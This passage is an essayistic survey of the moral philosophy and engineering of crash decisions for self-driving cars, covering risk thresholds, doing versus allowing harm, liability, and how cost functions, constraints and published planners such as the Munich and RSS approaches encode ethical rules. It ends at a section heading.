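- **Any risk is too much.** We may not act if there is any chance at all of killing an innocent person. This would forbid driving. At 1.2 deaths per hundred million miles, an ordinary ten-mile trip has about a one in eight million chance of ending in somebody's death, which is small but not zero.
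- **Only certainty counts.** The prohibition applies when we are completely sure that we will kill an innocent person, and otherwise we may weigh the consequences. Since we are hardly ever completely sure of anything, the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
- **There is a threshold.** We may not act if the probability is above some level, such as 5 per cent. Below that level, good enough consequences can justify the risk.

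A threshold looks like the sensible compromise, but it leads to a paradox. Suppose two skiers on different mountains are each about to kill ten people, and each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. We may shoot either of them, because 4 is less than 5. But if we shoot both, the probability of killing at least one innocent person, assuming the two cases are independent, is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

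or 7.84 per cent, and the rule forbids it. So we may shoot the first skier whether or not we shoot the second, and the second whether or not we shoot the first, but we may not shoot both.

It sometimes makes sense to allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. Huemer describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. Cutting one wire changes what cutting the other will do, whereas shooting one skier has no effect on what happens on the other mountain.

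An absolutist could accept the result and say that the threshold limits the total risk of everything we do. The second shot would then be wrong because of the first. Huemer objects that no criminal court could operate under such a rule. However careful each jury is, a large country that holds enough trials will almost certainly punish someone innocent. If each juror counted only the risks she had taken herself, one who had sat on an earlier case might need stronger evidence than the person beside her. A limit on total risk would also rule out large fleets of cars. At the rate for human drivers, the total risk passes 5 per cent after a little over 400,000 ten-mile trips. Waymo was giving about that many paid rides a week by the end of 2025. Its rides are often shorter and its cars seem to be safer, but that would only delay when the whole fleet had to stop.

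Another reply uses double effect. If the absolute prohibition covers only *intended* harm, a person driving to work does not risk breaking it, because she does not intend to hit anyone. Huemer thinks this fails for the skiers, since we would intend to harm them while unsure whether they were innocent. It is a good reply for ordinary driving, though, because it lets an absolutist reject Transplant and still drive. The absolutist then needs a separate duty of care to explain why nobody should speed past a school, and that duty cannot be absolute in the same way, because some risk remains at any speed.

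Some deontologists apply the threshold to each possible victim instead. On this view, a constraint protects individuals, so the risk we impose on each person is what matters. Neither skier has more than a 4 per cent chance of being an innocent person whom we kill, so we may shoot both. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi fleet may operate even though it will almost certainly kill someone eventually, because it exposes each person in the city to only a minute risk.

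Huemer tests this idea with a soldier who can end a just war, and save far more people than he kills, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which will kill a million innocent people. A threshold of 10 per cent per person has the unacceptable result that he may not shoot the brother but may let the computer destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of being killed.

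The example is a serious objection to an absolute rule that consists only of a limit on individual risk. It is a weaker objection to making such a limit one requirement among several. Most societies already accept that traffic will kill an almost predictable number of people each year, and they would react very differently if everyone knew the victims' names in advance. The per-person limit also does not remove the paradox completely, because two manoeuvres that each put the same pedestrian at a 4 per cent risk are allowed separately but not together.

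Huemer recommends giving up absolutism, since a constraint can be very strong without being infinitely strong. If the weight against certainly killing an innocent person is W, the weight against a probability p of killing one is p × W. Suppose W equals a hundred lives. The surgeon in Transplant still may not operate, since he would save only five. A 4 per cent risk of killing an innocent skier counts as four lives against saving ten, and shooting both skiers counts as eight against saving twenty, so the paradox disappears. This is a form of "threshold" deontology, and it gives Keeling the number his method requires.

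Where to set the threshold is a familiar problem. It matters every day when outcomes are uncertain, whereas it seemed to matter only in catastrophes when they were certain. Suppose that driving fast in Kamm's driverless ambulance case raises the patient's chance of surviving by one percentage point but creates a one in 20,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. If the constraint against killing has a weight of a hundred lives, the risk to the pedestrian counts as 0.005 of a life against a gain of 0.01, so the ambulance may hurry. If the weight is a thousand lives, the risk counts as 0.05 and the ambulance may not hurry. Under either weight, the surgeon in Transplant may not operate, so that case cannot help the ambulance's programmers choose between them.

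## Whether a programmed swerve counts as killing

A constraint worth a hundred lives weighs only against killing, so an engineer using one would have to know which of a car's movements would kill someone and which would only let someone die. Many people assume that a car kills when it swerves and lets people die when it stays in its lane. An interview in Pacific Standard's *Is the Trolley Problem Derailing the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars?* includes the suggestion that engineers could build a machine that might allow a person to come to harm but would never steer into one person's lane to avoid five. Quartz's *The problem with the trolley problem* similarly says of Foot's tram that five people die unintentionally if the driver does nothing, and that he kills someone intentionally only if he steers.

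Foot disagreed. Her driver injures people whichever track he takes, because he is driving the thing that hits them. Woollard's account of doing harm in *The New Trolley Problem* supports Foot. On this account, a person does harm when an unbroken chain of facts, mostly about what happened rather than what failed to happen, leads from her behaviour to the harm. Suppose a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives straight to hospital. If he clears the road by pushing a boulder down a slope and it crushes Victor, he has killed Victor. If the boulder is already rolling and Bob doesn't stop to block it with his car, he has only let Victor die, because his car is connected with the death only by not being in the way.

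A car that stays in its lane and runs someone over is connected with the death much more directly, because its own forward motion kills the pedestrian. Woollard adds that if a driver is too frightened to steer his skidding car away from a pedestrian, we still think he did the harm, although he kept perfectly still. By this standard, keeping to the lane is an omission only when the danger comes from something other than the car. Keeling's skidding motorcyclist is an example, since a car that brakes and lets him slide into the crowd has not hit anybody.

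### Who is acting?

The frightened driver is at least holding the wheel. When nobody is, the verdict depends on whom we treat as the agent:

| Agent | Keeping to the lane | Swerving | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, acting through its car | Kills | Kills | Driver |
| The programmer, as an outsider | Lets die | Kills | Switch |
| A passenger with no controls | Neither | Neither | None |
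| The car, if it is an agent | Kills | Kills | Driver |
| The car, if it is only a machine | Causes deaths, as a landslide does | Causes deaths, as a landslide does | None |

If five people are ahead and one is to the side, Foot's view of Driver implies that the car must swerve. Anyone who treats the choice as a version of Switch might think swerving is optional, which was Thomson's view of Switch in 1985, or forbidden, which was her view in 2008.

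*Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White, 2018) suggests that the software's designer is arguably more like Thomson's bystander than Foot's driver. But the bystander comes across a trolley that other people set in motion, while a car company builds the vehicle, sends it onto the road and determines how it will respond. "Brake and stay in lane" takes as much programming as "swerve". Woollard similarly argues that programmers already have to make the car respond somehow, so requiring one response rather than another doesn't in itself demand extra action from them. The company therefore seems closer to the driver. An individual programmer, who may have written a small part of the code years earlier, is harder to classify.

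A passenger who can press a stop button is in a different position from one who can't. Quinn imagined a man on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. He sees someone on the line and could stop the train by pulling a cord, but the five would die because of the delay. Quinn thought the man does harm if he lets the train run on, because he controls it and wants it to continue. Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right test. If I see a log rolling towards my enemy and could block it with a stone, but let it roll because I want him hurt, I have only allowed the harm. Quinn could answer that I don't control the log as the passenger controls the train. He would find the frightened driver harder to explain, because that driver does harm without intending it.

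Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves think a self-driving car can't be an agent, because in their view acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, and these require consciousness. They consider such cars more like earthquakes than people. An earthquake has no duties, so we can judge it only by its results, and by the same reasoning the best machines would behave like consequentialists. It doesn't immediately follow that we may build them, since designing a machine to kill someone hardly seems better than killing that person directly. Christian List disagrees that agency requires consciousness. He thinks a company can act on beliefs and be morally responsible without being conscious, and that engineers could build a car that can do the same.

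In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard suspects that there may not yet be a correct answer to whether a programmed swerve counts as killing. We treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver's body partly by convention, and we may have to agree on a new convention for cars without drivers. She uses a case adapted from Kamm to show a limit on what we could agree. A self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die of her injuries, and if it goes on, it will crush the pedestrian. Plainly it should stop, but counting deaths cannot explain why, because one person dies either way. Some constraint has to protect the pedestrian, whoever we decide is acting.

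The permission to allow harm may not apply as well to self-driving cars. Keeling thought it would be too demanding to require a car to ram the motorcyclist to save the crowd. Woollard asks for whom it would be too demanding if the car is empty. People need to be free to refuse some rescues because their bodies are their own, but an empty car has no passenger whose life would be at risk. She sees no excessive burden in requiring the car to ram him, provided that doing so is permissible at all and that the owner and programmers are safe from legal blame.

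Passengers complicate this. If an occupied car drives into the path of a runaway lorry to shield a crowd, nobody has asked the passenger to do anything, but the car has carried her body into danger. The question is then whether others may put her there, rather than whether she may refuse to help. Woollard compares this to a version of Footbridge in which the person on the bridge is inside a heavy metal sphere, and the sphere's weight would stop the trolley.

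### Can a formula intend harm?

Double effect depends on what someone intends, but a planner compares numbers. Suppose a runaway lorry is heading for a bus queue, and a robotaxi could save the queue by pushing a small car into the lorry's path. A cost function that counts only deaths would treat the small car's driver like the man on the side track in Switch. An engineer could find the difference with Thomson's 1985 test, by deleting the small car from a simulation. The manoeuvre would then save nobody, so it works only by using the driver.

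The simulation shows that the collision is a means of saving the queue, but not that anyone intended it. If engineers programmed the software to use small cars as barriers, they intended such collisions. If the planner selected the manoeuvre only by minimising deaths, perhaps nobody at the company thought of it. The manoeuvre could still be wrong under FitzPatrick's version of double effect, because any plan to save the queue this way would have to include the collision.

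Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think that a machine's lack of reasons is itself a moral problem. They were writing about autonomous weapons. As *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, they wanted an objection that better technology could not remove and that would not apply just as well to driverless cars. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must have an attitude such as a belief or a desire.
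2. Machines have no such attitudes.
3. So a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if its decisions are as good as a person's.
4. It is wrong to leave decisions about life and death to something that cannot act for the right reasons, unless there is a strong enough justification.
5. So there is always a moral objection to deploying autonomous weapons, though other considerations may outweigh it.

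They support the fourth step with the example of a sociopathic soldier who kills only people he is permitted to kill, but to whom moral reasons mean nothing. We would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men as a matter of policy.

The objection is much less serious for cars as a whole than for weapons, because cars are made to carry people, not to attack them. But in a crash dilemma a car's software also determines who may die, and the objection seems to apply to that choice. One answer is that human beings are a poor standard of comparison. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably act for the right one but may not. Similarly, human drivers sometimes run people off the road in a rage, which no self-driving car has done.

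A better answer is that the reasons belong to the people who design the car. If I set up a monthly payment to a famine charity, the bank's computer doesn't care about hunger, but the gift is still made for my good reason. An engineer who sets a huge penalty for mounting the pavement, because people there have not agreed to share the risks of the road, has supplied a good reason for the car to stay off it. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers a similar idea about weapons, that their behaviour directly expresses their commanders' reasons for deploying them.

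This works best when the designers foresaw the kind of situation and wrote a rule for it. When a trained network picks a path that nobody can explain, the designers can say why they trained it as they did but not why it steered toward the motorcyclist. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) proposes a less demanding standard, which holds machines to what Kant called duties of right, or justice, but not to duties of virtue. A trader who keeps a contract only for fear of being sued has still done what justice requires, and on this view a car could too.

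### People who are not part of the traffic

Kamm objects to comparing cars with trolleys partly because the people in a crash may be unequally at fault. Nyholm reports that she also argues, in a 2020 chapter on the uses and abuses of the trolley problem, that many puzzles about cars have little to do with that problem, because they aren't about when a bystander may kill some of several equally innocent people to save the others.

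Hübner and White draw their distinction between involved and uninvolved people in a reply to Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argued that self-interested people would choose a rule that minimises harm. Gogoll and Müller reasoned that nobody knows what position they will occupy in a future crash, and that this rule gives everyone the best chance of survival. Hübner and White point out that the same reasoning supports a lottery John Harris proposed in 1975, in which a computer would pick a healthy person to be killed whenever that person's organs could save at least two patients. Everyone would be more likely to be saved by the lottery than killed by it, but it horrifies most of us.

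On one view, a car should minimise harm only among people already involved in the crash, and should not harm anyone uninvolved to do so. There are two ways to define who is uninvolved. The first, based on Foot's duties, is that a person is uninvolved if she would be unharmed were the car to take no action. This rules out swerving into an occupied lane as well as onto an occupied pavement. The second, based on Thomson's idea of claims, is that a person is uninvolved if she can reasonably expect to be safe where she is and has not chosen to enter traffic. By this definition, a motorcyclist in the next lane is involved, but someone drinking coffee on the pavement is not.

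Hübner and White don't choose between these accounts, but the one based on claims seems stronger. The other depends on a clear idea of what would happen if the car took no action, but a car's software is always selecting a path. They also admit that Foot might see only a conflict between negative duties, in which case the car should hit as few people as possible. The account based on claims explains why the café customer differs from the man on Foot's side track, who was at work on a railway line. Kamm similarly asks whether we may divert a trolley off its track and down a slope towards someone far from any track.

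### People who created the danger

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that we should ask how the danger arose. Three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, even though that would risk one life instead of three. The students are *liable* to bear the risk, meaning that making them bear it would not wrong them. They don't deserve to be hurt, but it would be unfair to endanger Sven for the sake of their fun.

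Kauppinen then changes the story so that the three men are running a marathon, and a misleading sign has sent them onto an open road that they have every reason to think is closed. In his view, their rights are intact, so the driver should steer towards the one pedestrian. He holds that a person is liable only if she acted voluntarily, could have known that she was creating a real risk of such a situation, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden.

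A careful passenger can meet all these conditions, because everybody knows that cars sometimes crash. If a fault sends her car towards a sunbather in a park, and the only alternative is a ravine, Kauppinen thinks the car should normally steer into the ravine. A human driver might be allowed to save herself, but the programmer's life is not at stake. Since the passenger is only slightly liable, he suggests that the car might pick at random, with perhaps a four in five chance of endangering her rather than the sunbather.

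Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that this passenger did only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can free her from blame without freeing her from liability, and that it is fairer for her to suffer the harm from her trip than for a stranger to suffer it. His argument is less convincing for people with no good alternative to using a car, and under his own conditions many of them would not be liable. Woollard agrees that responsibility for a risk matters but thinks it may also work indirectly, by making us more willing to say that the passenger does the harm her car does.

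### A child, a passenger and a café table

Suppose a five-year-old girl runs into the road, too close for the car to stop. The car can brake in its lane and hit her, steer into a wall and endanger its adult passenger, or mount the pavement and hit a man at a café table. Assume the risk of death is the same in each case.

On all the views, the car should not swerve into the man at the café, because he would be safe if it went straight on, he has not entered traffic, and he has created no significant danger. Choosing between the child and the passenger is harder. On the account based on Foot's duties, the child is involved and the passenger is not, so the car should brake, even though it will hit the child. On the account based on claims, the passenger has accepted the risks of traffic, while the child is in the road but too young to understand them. Kauppinen's conditions favour the child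 more clearly, since she could not have known what she was risking and the passenger could. On those conditions, the car should hit the wall, or at least be more likely to hit the wall than the child.

If the person in the road is a drunk adult who ran out for a bet, Kauppinen's verdict reverses, even though the car's path, its speed and the number of people at risk stay the same. If the person in the road and the passenger are both children, and the passenger's parents put her in the car, neither child is liable and his principle no longer favours one over the other.

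A car can usually tell a pavement from a road, but it would also have to judge what people knew and intended. Kauppinen thought no car in the near future could do this, and suggested that human drivers might have to take over where collisions with pedestrians are likely. The human drivers in his examples rely on simple clues, such as running clothes and the date of the marathon. Current AI models could probably pick these up from a camera image, though perhaps not in the half-second available. Handing control to a person also has problems, since the person may be distracted, as the safety driver was in the Uber crash.

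## Turning a moral theory into driving software

An engineer who has settled on a moral view about crashes still has to decide how to build it into the car's planner. Suppose she accepts that a car should not endanger someone on the pavement to save someone in the road. She can assign a large penalty to paths that cross the pavement, exclude those paths altogether, or put staying off the pavement first in a ranked list of priorities. In some crashes, these methods make the car move differently, even though all three are meant to express the same moral view.

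### Costs, constraints and ranked lists

A simple cost function might be

cost = w₁ × risk + w₂ × delay + w₃ × discomfort

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ fix how much of one thing the planner will accept in exchange for another. A cost function always produces an answer, because some path always has the lowest total. The drawback is that everything has a price. However large w₁ is, a long enough delay will outweigh a small enough risk. To some extent we want this, since a car that never accepted any risk to save time would never leave the garage.

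A hard constraint removes paths before the planner ranks them. "Never enter the pavement" deletes every path that touches the pavement, however good it is in other respects, and the planner takes the best of those left. But several constraints together may delete every path, and this is most likely in a crash dilemma. The software then needs a fallback, or it will have no movement to carry out.

A planner with a ranked list of aims finds the paths that do best on the most important aim and uses the second aim only to choose among those. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. If every path breaks the top rule, the planner can still choose the one that breaks it least. Hong Wang and colleagues published a planner of this type in 2020.

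A ranked list of aims is very sensitive to small differences in the first aim. If that aim is to minimise the risk to pedestrians, a path with a risk of 0.100 beats one with a risk of 0.101, even if it sends the passenger into a wall. Treating risks within, say, 0.005 of each other as equal avoids this but can make the ranking circular. Suppose three paths have pedestrian risks of 0.100, 0.104 and 0.108, and the passenger is safest on the third and least safe on the first. The third path then beats the second, the second beats the first, and the first beats the third. A designer can prevent this by keeping only paths within 0.005 of the lowest pedestrian risk available, in which case the planner takes the second path. But if a parked car then blocks the first path, the planner switches to the third, although nothing about the second or third has changed.

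### One crash, three answers

A car is heading for two pedestrians and cannot stop in time. It can brake in its lane, swerve onto the pavement, where a bystander is standing, or steer into a barrier. Everyone not mentioned in a row of this table is safe if the car makes that movement:

| Movement | Chance of death | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 for each of two pedestrians | 0.60 | 0.30 |
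| Swerve onto the pavement | 0.35 for the bystander | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Hit the barrier | 0.40 for the passenger | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A rule that minimises expected deaths sends the car onto the pavement. A rule that minimises the highest risk to any one person makes it brake, because neither pedestrian's risk is above 0.30. If the engineer bans steering at uninvolved people and then minimises expected deaths, the car hits the barrier, because that gives 0.40 expected deaths and braking gives 0.60. Each movement is therefore right under one of three respectable rules. The ban alone doesn't determine what the car does, because if the engineer combines it with minimising the highest individual risk, the car brakes.

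Now suppose the software has slightly misjudged the bystander's risk, which is really 0.41. With the correct figure, the first rule would have chosen the barrier, so an error of 0.06 has moved the danger from the passenger to someone on the pavement. No planner can estimate a stranger's chance of death that precisely. The other two rules give the same answers as before, because braking still has the lowest individual risk and the ban had already excluded the pavement. But if the software mistakes the pavement for a parking lane, the ban no longer protects the bystander at all.

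### Rewriting a constraint as a cost

Engineers might avoid the choice between costs and constraints if a cost function could reproduce a constraint. Philosophers have debated a more general version of this question, called "consequentializing". Consequentializing a deontological theory means ranking outcomes so that always choosing the best one gives the same verdicts as the theory. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever is relevant about an act under the theory and build it into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, the broken promise gets a "lexically prior negative weight", so avoiding it takes priority over all other considerations.

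In the example, the engineer could multiply the risk to uninvolved people by a weight W. The weighted risk is then 0.35 × W for the pavement and still 0.40 for the barrier, so any weight above about 1.15 leads to the same choice as the ban. We therefore can't tell from this crash whether she has used a weight of two or an absolute prohibition. The difference appears when the bystander's risk is lower. With a weight of two, the car will swerve onto the pavement once that risk falls below 0.20, and with a weight of a hundred it will do so below 0.004. Only an infinite weight rules out the swerve however small the risk. A finite weight therefore replaces an absolute constraint with a very strong one, which Huemer thinks we should prefer anyway when risk is involved.

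It is harder to decide whose acts to count. Consequentialists who want to condemn the surgeon in Transplant may let the value of an outcome depend on who is acting, and consequentializers usually do the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. He has a special responsibility for his own promises, so the outcome in which he keeps his word ranks higher from his point of view.

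For a car, this means giving more weight to deaths that the car itself causes. The engineer must decide what "itself" covers. Suppose a fault has sent two of a company's robotaxis towards two pedestrians, and a third can block them only by running over somebody else. The third car should not intervene if its cost function counts killings by that car alone, but it should kill one person to prevent two killings if the function counts those by all the company's vehicles. Most deontologists would condemn that, as they condemn the surgeon who cuts up a healthy man to save patients she herself has poisoned. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers still dispute whether a consequentialist can explain why a person may not break a constraint even to reduce her own violations of it.

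Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialized at all. He takes consequentialism to mean that everyone ought to maximise one and the same thing, and shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Given the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right for everybody. Abe's special responsibility for his own promises violates this.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate this, because every option may break one of them.
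- **Dominance.** If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second can never be right while the first is available.

The planner that treats nearly equal risks as ties violates dominance. When all three paths are open, its rule makes the second path right and the third wrong, but when the first path is unavailable, the third is right and the second is wrong. No single ranking of the paths can therefore reproduce the planner's choices, though an engineer can easily program it.

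Moral dilemmas matter less to an engineer, because the car must do something even if every option is wrong. Martin Peterson has suggested representing a dilemma with a circular ranking, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This represents the idea that every option is wrong, but a planner that minimizes cost can't use it. An ordinary cost function always gives the planner a best path, but the output doesn't show whether that path is good or only the least bad of several wrong ones. The company would have to record this separately, since it may affect whether the company owes someone an apology.

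A theory that matches another's verdicts may still be a different theory. Brown compares this worry to hiring someone to paint your red house blue, only for him to build a blue copy and leave yours red. Some philosophers separately object that consequentializing loses the original theory's explanation of its verdicts. On a deontological view, the reason not to run over the bystander is a fact about him, that he is not there for others to use. Christopher Howard complains that a consequentialist who makes the ranking depend on the agent has to replace this reason with a self-indulgent preference for clean hands. Defenders such as Douglas Portmore answer that respect for the victim can itself explain why the agent should prefer not to kill him.

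Engineers can mostly stay out of that dispute. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory purely as a tool, so that decision theory can extend it to cases where the facts are uncertain, as they always are for a planner. But the missing explanation creates a practical problem. Suppose a programmer finds that the software assigns the pavement a weight of a hundred, two years after the weight was set, and the city has since turned some pavements into shared lanes for bicycles and delivery robots. She can't tell from the number whether people there still have the claim that justified it, so somebody has to record the reason as well.

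### A planner that shares out risk

*Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025) cites a review which found that most publications on ethical theories for self-driving cars do not mention technical implementation. The best-known exception comes from the Technical University of Munich. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published open-source code for a planner that combines all three forms of rule.

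For each candidate path, the planner estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The probabilities are based on a neural network's predictions. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, calculated from mass, speed, angle and point of impact using a model the researchers fitted to American crash records. They deliberately left out age and sex. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more in a collision. When a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, their formula gives a speed change of about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and about 2 km/h for the car.

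Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity and considers only the highest level that contains any. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level, so the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would be too dangerous. When nothing better is available, paths above the limit become eligible, which solves the problem of constraints that delete everything. The planner then ignores comfort and travel time and minimises a risk cost built from four principles:

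- **Overall risk:** the average of everybody's risks.
- **Equality:** the average difference between two people's risks.
- **The worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The discount is never complete, so the car never stops caring what happens to them.

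The formula gives an interesting result for the crash with the barrier. Assume that every collision is certain, use the chance of death as the harm score, weight the first three principles equally and leave out responsibility:

| | Brake | Pavement | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.150 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| Equality | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| Worst-off | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| Total | 0.650 | 0.613 | 0.700 |

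The car swerves onto the pavement. If the bystander's risk is 0.41, the total for the pavement rises to about 0.72 and the car brakes instead. Under the rule of minimising expected deaths, it would have switched to the barrier.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights for all the principles. They compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. The crash results were less clear, since people outside the car suffered about as much total harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes. They did not test the responsibility principle,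 because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the Munich researchers had taken some of the principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. They do conflict in the table, where the pavement has the lower overall risk but braking is better for the worst-off. The weights exist to settle such conflicts, so the objection doesn't defeat the approach. But choosing the weights is then the moral decision, and the researchers leave that to society.

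The equality principle has a worse problem, which is that it can favor a path that endangers someone and helps nobody. Suppose one path gives Ann a risk of 0.3 and Bob none, and another gives Ann the same 0.3 and Bob 0.1. The second path raises the average risk by 0.05 but lowers the difference between them by 0.10, so a planner that weights these two quantities equally will choose it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. An engineer could prevent it by using equality only to break near-ties, or by first deleting any path that is worse than another path for someone and better for no one.

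Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's own perspective. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its software may correctly calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver cannot predict what the car will do. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This second criticism seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula depends on mass and treats pedestrians separately from people in vehicles.

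Their own planner estimates each risk twice, once from the car's side and once from the other road user's, and minimises the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car using it accepted 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk to itself than an egoistic car, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. A purely altruistic car, which counted only the others' perspectives, did worst overall because it took so much risk on itself. The car using the planner also merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers never reacted to the car, so the percentages may not hold in real traffic.

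Other researchers train their planners by trial and error. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that a car should anticipate ethical problems in everyday driving before they become emergencies.

### Never causing a crash

Another approach is to program the car to avoid being at fault. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of driving rules called responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS, developed at the Israeli company Mobileye. They thought it impractical to prove a car safe by counting miles. Showing that it kills someone only once in a billion hours would take about thirty billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. They also accepted that no car can guarantee it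 will avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on all sides can do nothing if another car swerves into it. They aimed instead for a car that never *causes* a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. In their model, there would be no crashes if everybody followed the rules.

The rule for following another car shows how this works. The car behind must keep at least this distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

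Here v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can (B), while the rear car keeps accelerating at a until it responds and then brakes only at a moderate rate (b). If both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, the response time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², the gap must be about 40 metres. Someone has to choose those values, and cautious choices slow traffic. The company wanted to settle them with regulators.

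These are constraints in the engineering sense. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates them in deontic logic, a formal language of obligation and permission, so that people can work out what follows from them. A car is obligated to avoid aggressive driving but permitted to drive assertively.

RSS offers little help in a crash dilemma. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says that if an object suddenly appears in the road, the car must veer into the next lane, even across a line it should not cross, provided this would not cause a different collision. In the example, swerving toward either the pavement or the barrier would cause a different collision. The rule therefore permits neither swerve, without any comparison of 0.60 with 0.35 or 0.40, and the car presumably brakes and hits the pedestrians.

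Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, worked with engineers at Ford to fill this gap. He thinks the answer lies in the social contract drivers already have with one another. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) explains his view that a car owes every road user a duty of care and should obey traffic law unless it must break it to avoid a collision. If someone else breaches that duty, say by running a red light, the car must still do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, but it may not involve anyone else in the conflict. The car never compares one person's likely injuries with another's.

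This is close to Hübner and White's view that a car should not harm people outside the traffic situation, and a planner can likewise apply it without estimating anyone's chance of death. It also protects drivers in the next lane who are obeying the rules. If the two pedestrians in the example ran out against a red light, the car brakes and does not endanger the bystander. The proposal works less well when nobody created the conflict, as in the mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes that Gerdes mentions. A ban on involving others doesn't determine which of two blameless people the car should endanger if both are already in its way.

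Hölzer also wants braking, rather than evasive action, to be the default in a crash, mainly because more ambitious recommendations don't account for what the technology can do. All these approaches lead to braking in the example, although it has the highest number of expected deaths (0.60). Anyone defending them has to argue either that expected deaths in a single crash are the wrong measure, or that cars that brake predictably will save more people over a year than cars that calculate the expected deaths for each option.

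### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Ordinary driving also requires choices between moral considerations. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* and sorted the reasons they gave into thirteen categories. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule when asked about a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid double line.

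*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), from the Delft group, adds a supervisor to an ordinary planner for a car stuck behind a cyclist. The supervisor gives separate scores, from 0 to 1, for the policymaker, who wants the car in its lane, the cyclist, who wants space, and the driver, who wants to arrive. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner must look for a new path, and it may then reduce the penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road. In the one scenario they simulated, the ordinary car stayed behind the cyclist for the whole 35 seconds. The supervised car followed for 11.5 seconds, then overtook and finished in 18 seconds.

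The scores make it easy to explain why the car changed its plan. They don't settle what to do when reasons conflict, as the researchers acknowledge, since the alarm only triggers replanning. The thresholds also contain moral judgments that are easy to miss. The policymaker's score falls as e^(−0.2d), where d is how many metres the car has crossed the centre line, so the car can be nearly 1.8 metres over before that score triggers the alarm. The driver's score triggers it when the car has been following for less than two seconds longer than he tolerates. Using 0.7 as the threshold for both scores treats these as equally serious, which is a substantial claim.

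### Learning ethics from two raters

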